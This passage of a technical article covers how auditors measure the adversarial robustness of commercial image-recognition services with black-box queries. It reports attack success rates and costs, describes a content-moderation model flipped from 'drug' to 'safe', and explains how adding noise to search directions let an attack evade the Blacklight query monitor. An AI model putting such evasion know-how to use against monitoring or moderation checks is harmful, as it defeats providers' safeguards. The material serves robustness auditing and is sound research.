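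This result covers one image. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that obtaining the result took about 170 gradient estimates and 20,000 queries.

The service also returned "snow", "winter" and "ice" for the altered picture, all of which are correct. When a service returns a list, the tester has to decide what counts as a changed answer, and the radius depends on that decision. Ilyas and colleagues wanted "dog" to be the top label. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, SimBA had to remove all three original top labels, and succeeded on 70% of 50 random images after 5,000 calls to the same Google service. An earlier label-only attack succeeded on 25% with the same number of calls.

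*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) counted any change of the top label as a success, which is an easier goal because replacing "skiing" with "ski" would count. With the help of 20 surrogate models, its attack succeeded on 91% of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries, at an L-infinity limit of 12/255.

Bhagoji and others (2017) attacked content-moderation models from Clarifai, which returned class probabilities. In one of their examples, the service labelled a picture "drug", but labelled it "safe" after they changed its colour values by up to 32 each on a 0 to 255 scale.

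Several recent tests also rely on surrogates. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports a 92% success rate on 50 images against Baidu's object-recognition service, where the goal was to mislead the top three categories. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval is 81% to 98%. The attack starts from a perturbation computed on a surrogate, and it succeeded on many of the images before using all its queries.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested pure transfer attacks on four Chinese services. Without any perturbation, the services classified only 47% (Tencent) to 81% (Alibaba) of the images correctly. One attack, GRA, reduced accuracy to 17.5% on Tencent and 25.3% on Alibaba. Alibaba remained more accurate under attack, but it appears less robust than Tencent if one counts only images that each service originally classified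 correctly, because it lost 69% of its correct answers and Tencent lost 63%.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of a large radius. In *GreedyPixel* (2025), three transfer attacks changed between 8% and 20% of a local ResNet-50's labels at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The GreedyPixel attack, which combines a surrogate model with up to 20,000 score queries, changed 60%.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports the most informative recent test, which ran DPAttack and ADBA on four services with ImageNet photographs. Both attacks use only the returned label, without a surrogate model. The table shows DPAttack's results with its adaptive block size. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

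| Service | L-infinity limit | ADBA success | ADBA queries | DPAttack success | DPAttack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 0.05 | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| | 0.1 | 99% | 70 | 100% | 16 |
| Google | 0.05 | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| | 0.1 | 68% | 26 | 100% | 16 |
| Tencent | 0.05 | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| | 0.1 | 56% | 35 | 97% | 16 |
| Baidu | 0.05 | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |
| | 0.1 | 80% | 27 | 99% | 16 |

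A tester who ran only ADBA on Tencent's service would learn that at least a third of the test images have a radius of 0.05 or less. DPAttack raises that lower bound to three quarters. ADBA's low query counts suggest that its runs on three of the services had small budgets, so with more queries it might have caught up with DPAttack, as it did on a local ResNet-50.

The live services also look easier to fool than that local model, on which DPAttack succeeded for 55% of images within 50 queries. The services' models may be less robust. Another possible explanation is that a general labelling service probably has many overlapping labels, so a small change could swap two names for the same object. The success rates can't distinguish these explanations, but an auditor could tell them apart by having people check whether each new label is wrong.

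### Between the upload and the model

A provider usually resizes an image before the model classifies it. Suppose a service accepts 448-by-448 images and averages each 2-by-2 block of pixels into one. To shift the average by some amount with the smallest L2 change, a tester has to shift all four pixels by that amount, so the L2 distance is twice as large on the submitted image as on the resized one. The L-infinity distance is the same on both. If the service instead keeps one pixel from each block, the tester can leave the other three unchanged, and the L2 distance is also the same on both.

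Resizing therefore doesn't bias a radius measured on the uploaded image, but in L2 that radius can be twice the one measured on the resized image the model receives. Two auditors who upload the same photograph at different sizes could get different L2 radii for the same service, so an audit report has to state the image size as well as the norm.

Most services accept image files with 256 levels per colour value, a restriction that laboratory tests often ignore, and many attacks change values by fractions of a level. For example, the Boundary Attack's median L2 distance on ImageNet photographs is about 0.12, which would be 0.08 of a level per value if the change were spread evenly. Saving the image as an ordinary file would round each value to a whole level and remove that change. A laboratory estimate of the robustness radius can therefore be too low for these services.

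Compression can bias the estimate in either direction. If the service compresses every upload, small changes may disappear before they reach the model, which leaves less information for the search and tends to make the estimated distance too large. If compression happens after the search, for instance when a website recompresses images before passing them on, the adversarial example may stop working, and the estimated distance is then too small for images sent that way.

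Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, measured the second effect on a local ResNet. They altered photographs of cats, within an L-infinity limit of 0.1, until the model classified them as dogs, and then applied JPEG compression. They counted an image as surviving if the model's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. Only 2% of SimBA's images and 15% of Square Attack's survived. Their own attack, ECLIPSE, blurs its gradient estimates to produce coarser changes, but only 19% of its images survived.

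Searches for the radius will probably be affected at least as badly, because they end as close to the decision boundary as possible. An auditor should save each final image as a file, upload it the way customers do, and report its distance only if the system still gives it the new label.

### Scores, random answers and model updates

Services that return only part of their scores make a search much more expensive. Ilyas and colleagues measured this on a local ImageNet classifier, with randomly chosen target classes and an L-infinity limit of 0.05:

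| What the attacker sees | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries, but a tester with a fixed budget will still tend to find larger distances when the service withholds scores. Rounding scores has a similar effect. If a service rounds to whole percentages, a step that lowers the score by 0.3 points usually leaves the reported score unchanged, so the tester has to take larger steps or search with labels alone. Both restrictions bias the estimated radius upwards because they increase the distances found without moving the decision boundary.

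Random answers can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on how often a new label must recur before the tester accepts it. Testers can reproduce each other's results only if they use the same rule for accepting labels.

A provider may also replace the model without telling its customers. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's service in December 2017, and anyone who repeats the attack now will be testing whatever model Google runs today. An update during a search is worse, because the resulting distance may be wrong for both models. It may be too large or too small for the new model, depending on which way the boundary moved.

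Auditors can detect many model updates by sending a fixed set of images at the start and end of each day. Images close to the decision boundary are the most useful because a small change to the model is most likely to alter their labels. After the last search, the auditor should resend all the adversarial examples and discard any that no longer work. The distances to the remaining examples are valid upper bounds on the service's robustness radii on that date.

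### Monitoring of unusual queries

Searches send many nearly identical images, which a provider can detect. Blacklight, a defence from 2022, computes a fingerprint of each query and raises an alarm when too many recent fingerprints match. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested Blacklight on a local vision transformer with up to 100 queries per image, and counted an attack as a failure once Blacklight detected it. Blacklight detected HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA every time, after an average of 9, 5 and 2 queries respectively.

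Blacklight detected the ordinary form of DPAttack on 76.5% of images, and the attack succeeded on 24.5%. A small modification, adding random noise to each search direction, stopped the fingerprints from matching. Blacklight then detected none of the attacks, and the success rate rose to 43%.

A provider can also inspect each image separately. Panebianco and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones by their frequency patterns. Its area under the curve was 0.96 for Square Attack and 0.50 for ECLIPSE, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

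Monitoring raises the estimated radius because it ends searches early. An auditor measuring only the model can ask the provider to exempt the test account from monitoring. If the audit is meant to measure how well the whole service resists an outsider, the auditor should leave monitoring on and report blocked searches separately, since a more careful attacker might avoid detection.

### The cost of a million queries

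A test of 100 images with 10,000 queries each takes one million queries. In 2025, Google's list price for label detection was $1.50 per 1,000 images after a small free allowance, so the test would cost about $1,500. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues calculated that a million queries to Clarifai would cost $2,400. Running five searches per image, each from a different starting point, would raise the cost at Google's price to about $7,500.

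These amounts are small for a professional audit but can be prohibitive for a volunteer. Time may be a bigger obstacle. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists the rate limits of several face-recognition services, which can be used to calculate how long a million queries would take.

| Service | Rate limit | Time for a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Face, free tier | 20 per minute | 35 days |
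| Face++, basic commercial plan | about 3 per second | 4 days |
| Azure Face, paid tier | 10 per second | 28 hours |
| Amazon Rekognition, image requests | 25 to 100 per second | 3 to 11 hours |

These times assume that the service always has queries to process. A single search often has to wait for one answer before choosing the next query, so the tester would need to search on many images at once. If rate limits force a smaller query budget, the estimated radius will tend to be larger.

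At about 20 queries per image, DPAttack could test 100 images for around $3, but finding how far their radii fall below 0.05 requires the larger budget.

### Language and multimodal models

A tester can define a radius for a text classifier by choosing a distance, such as the number of words changed. But this distance doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to "the film was good" changes one word and should change the label, whereas a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and shouldn't change the label. Researchers can usually assume that changing an image by 8/255 per colour value doesn't turn a cat into a dog, but there is no distance below which they can safely make the same assumption about text.

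One remedy is to count only changes that preserve the correct label. If D is the distance and c(x) is the correct label of text x, the radius becomes

r(x) = min { D(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) and c(x′) = c(x) }

The radius is never smaller when edits must also preserve the correct label. A one-word edit that flips the model's answer therefore proves that the radius is at most one word only if the correct label stays the same. Querying the model can't determine whether it does, so the tester needs a person or a separate model to judge the edited text, and the upper bound is only as reliable as that judgement.

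In practice, studies mostly report an attack success rate instead of a distance. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tests the decision model Jev on texts it classifies correctly and measures the share of texts where an attack changes the answer. It then repeats the calculation using only edited texts that keep the reference label. This excludes many of the changed answers, so the raw rate can overstate how often the model is wrong.

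Charmer, an attack that queries the model repeatedly as it searches, had the highest success rate both before and after the check in all four groups of texts on which the researchers ran all eight editing methods. Combining the methods found more failures than Charmer alone or ordinary paraphrasing. Testers could turn such results into upper bounds on the robustness radius, such as "no more than three words for half of the texts", by recording how many words each surviving example changes.

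Chatbots create a further difficulty because their answers have no fixed set of labels. Two differently worded answers may mean the same thing, so the tester needs a rule that sorts answers into groups such as "harmful" and "harmless". The radius then depends on both the chatbot and the rule. If the chatbot's answers vary randomly, the tester also has to decide how often the answer must change.

For models that accept both images and text, a tester can keep the text fixed and measure the change to the image. CLIP, for example, compares an image with a list of captions and picks the best match, so with a fixed list it works as an ordinary classifier. Adding a caption to the list can reduce the radius but not increase it, as long as the original answer remains the best match.

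*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* ran DPAttack on a large CLIP model with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The attack succeeded on 50% of images with 100 queries, 78.5% with 1,000 and 100% with 40,000. The images on which it failed with 1,000 queries therefore had adversarial examples within the limit.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and others (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than queries. In their view, black-box tests can produce misleading results, don't let auditors examine the parts of a system separately, and offer little help in correcting the faults they find. With access to the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings, and fine-tune it to reveal hidden abilities. Casper and others also want auditors to see documentation, training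 data and the developer's own test results.

Square Attack missed many adversarial examples on robust ImageNet models, and Sign-OPT greatly overestimated the robustness radius of tree ensembles. Both results support the earlier point about stronger attacks, because an auditor limited to these searches could have approved a system that an attacker with better information would defeat.

Weights help much less with lower bounds, because exact verifiers can't yet handle models of commercial size. An auditor who obtains the weights of a large model will therefore usually get a tighter upper bound, not a proof of safety. (Denoised smoothing proves a lower bound from queries alone, but only for a service that adds noise and takes a vote.)

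Query-only testing has its own advantages. It covers the whole service, including the resizing, compression and filters that a file of weights leaves out. The provider doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. Outsiders can repeat the test without asking permission, and a provider who doesn't recognise their accounts can't easily treat their queries differently.

In practice, outsiders have limited freedom to test deployed systems. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* acknowledges that its tests may technically have violated the providers' terms of service. The researchers used registered accounts, paid the required fees and kept the number of queries low. An auditor who needs a million queries may not be able to test as discreetly. A model update can also make the result impossible to repeat.

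Casper and others propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to protect trade secrets. A developer could, for example, let auditors run white-box methods through a restricted interface that never reveals the weights, or have them work on a secure site under a confidentiality agreement.

An auditor with both kinds of access can use the weights to search for adversarial examples and then send them to the live service. Sending 1,000 examples five times each takes 5,000 queries, which would cost about $7.50 at Google's 2025 price. Each example that works on the service proves an upper bound on the service's robustness radius at the original image. If hardly any work, the provider may process images in a way the auditor didn't know about, or may have handed over the weights of a different model.

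The access an audit needs also depends on the claim it has to support. Suppose a contract requires a radius of at least 0.05. A single adversarial example at 0.03 shows that the service fails this requirement, but no number of failed searches can show that the service meets it. If the developer may be dishonest, even access to the weights may not be enough, because some backdoors are undetectable.

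### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples, the Act's term for inputs designed to make the model make a mistake. After a postponement, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The article doesn't specify a norm, a minimum radius or a query budget.

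For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems. When an independent body carries out the assessment, Annex VII of the Act allows it to examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. Casper and others, by contrast, consider access to the weights necessary for a rigorous audit.

The rules for general-purpose models are more flexible. Article 92 allows the European Commission to request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

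International standards describe methods for testing robustness but do not set a passing score. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) divides robustness tests for neural networks into statistical methods, formal methods such as exact verification, and empirical methods such as searches for adversarial examples. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, but an auditor who can only query the model can rarely apply them.

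In the United States, NIST, the national standards institute, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework under which organisations evaluate and document security and resilience. NIST's guide to adversarial machine learning (2025) classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge and covers both score-based and label-only attacks. None of these documents specifies how to report a radius found by search, so a provider could follow them all and still publish a robustness figure that nobody can interpret.

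### What an audit report should state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to see how hard the auditor searched. For each radius or set of radii, an audit report should therefore state:

- **Norm:** the norm, the range of pixel values, and the size and file format of the uploaded images.
- **Access:** whether the auditor saw labels, some scores or all scores, and whether surrogate models or the weights were available.
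- **Budget:** the number of queries per image, including repeats and failed runs, and any rate limits or blocked accounts.
- **Method:** the attacks and their settings, the number of starting points, and the rule for deciding that an answer had changed.
- **Sample:** how the auditor chose the inputs, how many there were, and whether the service labelled them correctly before any change.
- **Failed searches:** the share of inputs for which no attack found an adversarial example.
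- **Date:** when the test took place, the model version if known, and whether the adversarial examples still worked at the end.

Auditors should report every radius as "no larger than" the value found. For example, an auditor might write that an image's L2 radius is no larger than 1.8 at 224 by 224 pixels, after 10,000 label-only queries. If the search fails for an input, the auditor should report "no bound found" and the query budget, rather than the largest distance tried.

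An auditor can also draw a conclusion about inputs outside the sample if the sample is random. Suppose the auditor tests 100 randomly chosen images and sorts the distances from smallest to largest, with failed searches at the end. The chance that 59 or more of the 100 distances fall below the true median is less than 5%, so the 59th distance is an upper limit on the median at 95% confidence. If it is 2.1, the auditor can report that at least half of all such images have a radius no larger than 2.1. This conclusion holds with up to 41 failed searches, and the only assumption about the model is that it stays the same during the test.
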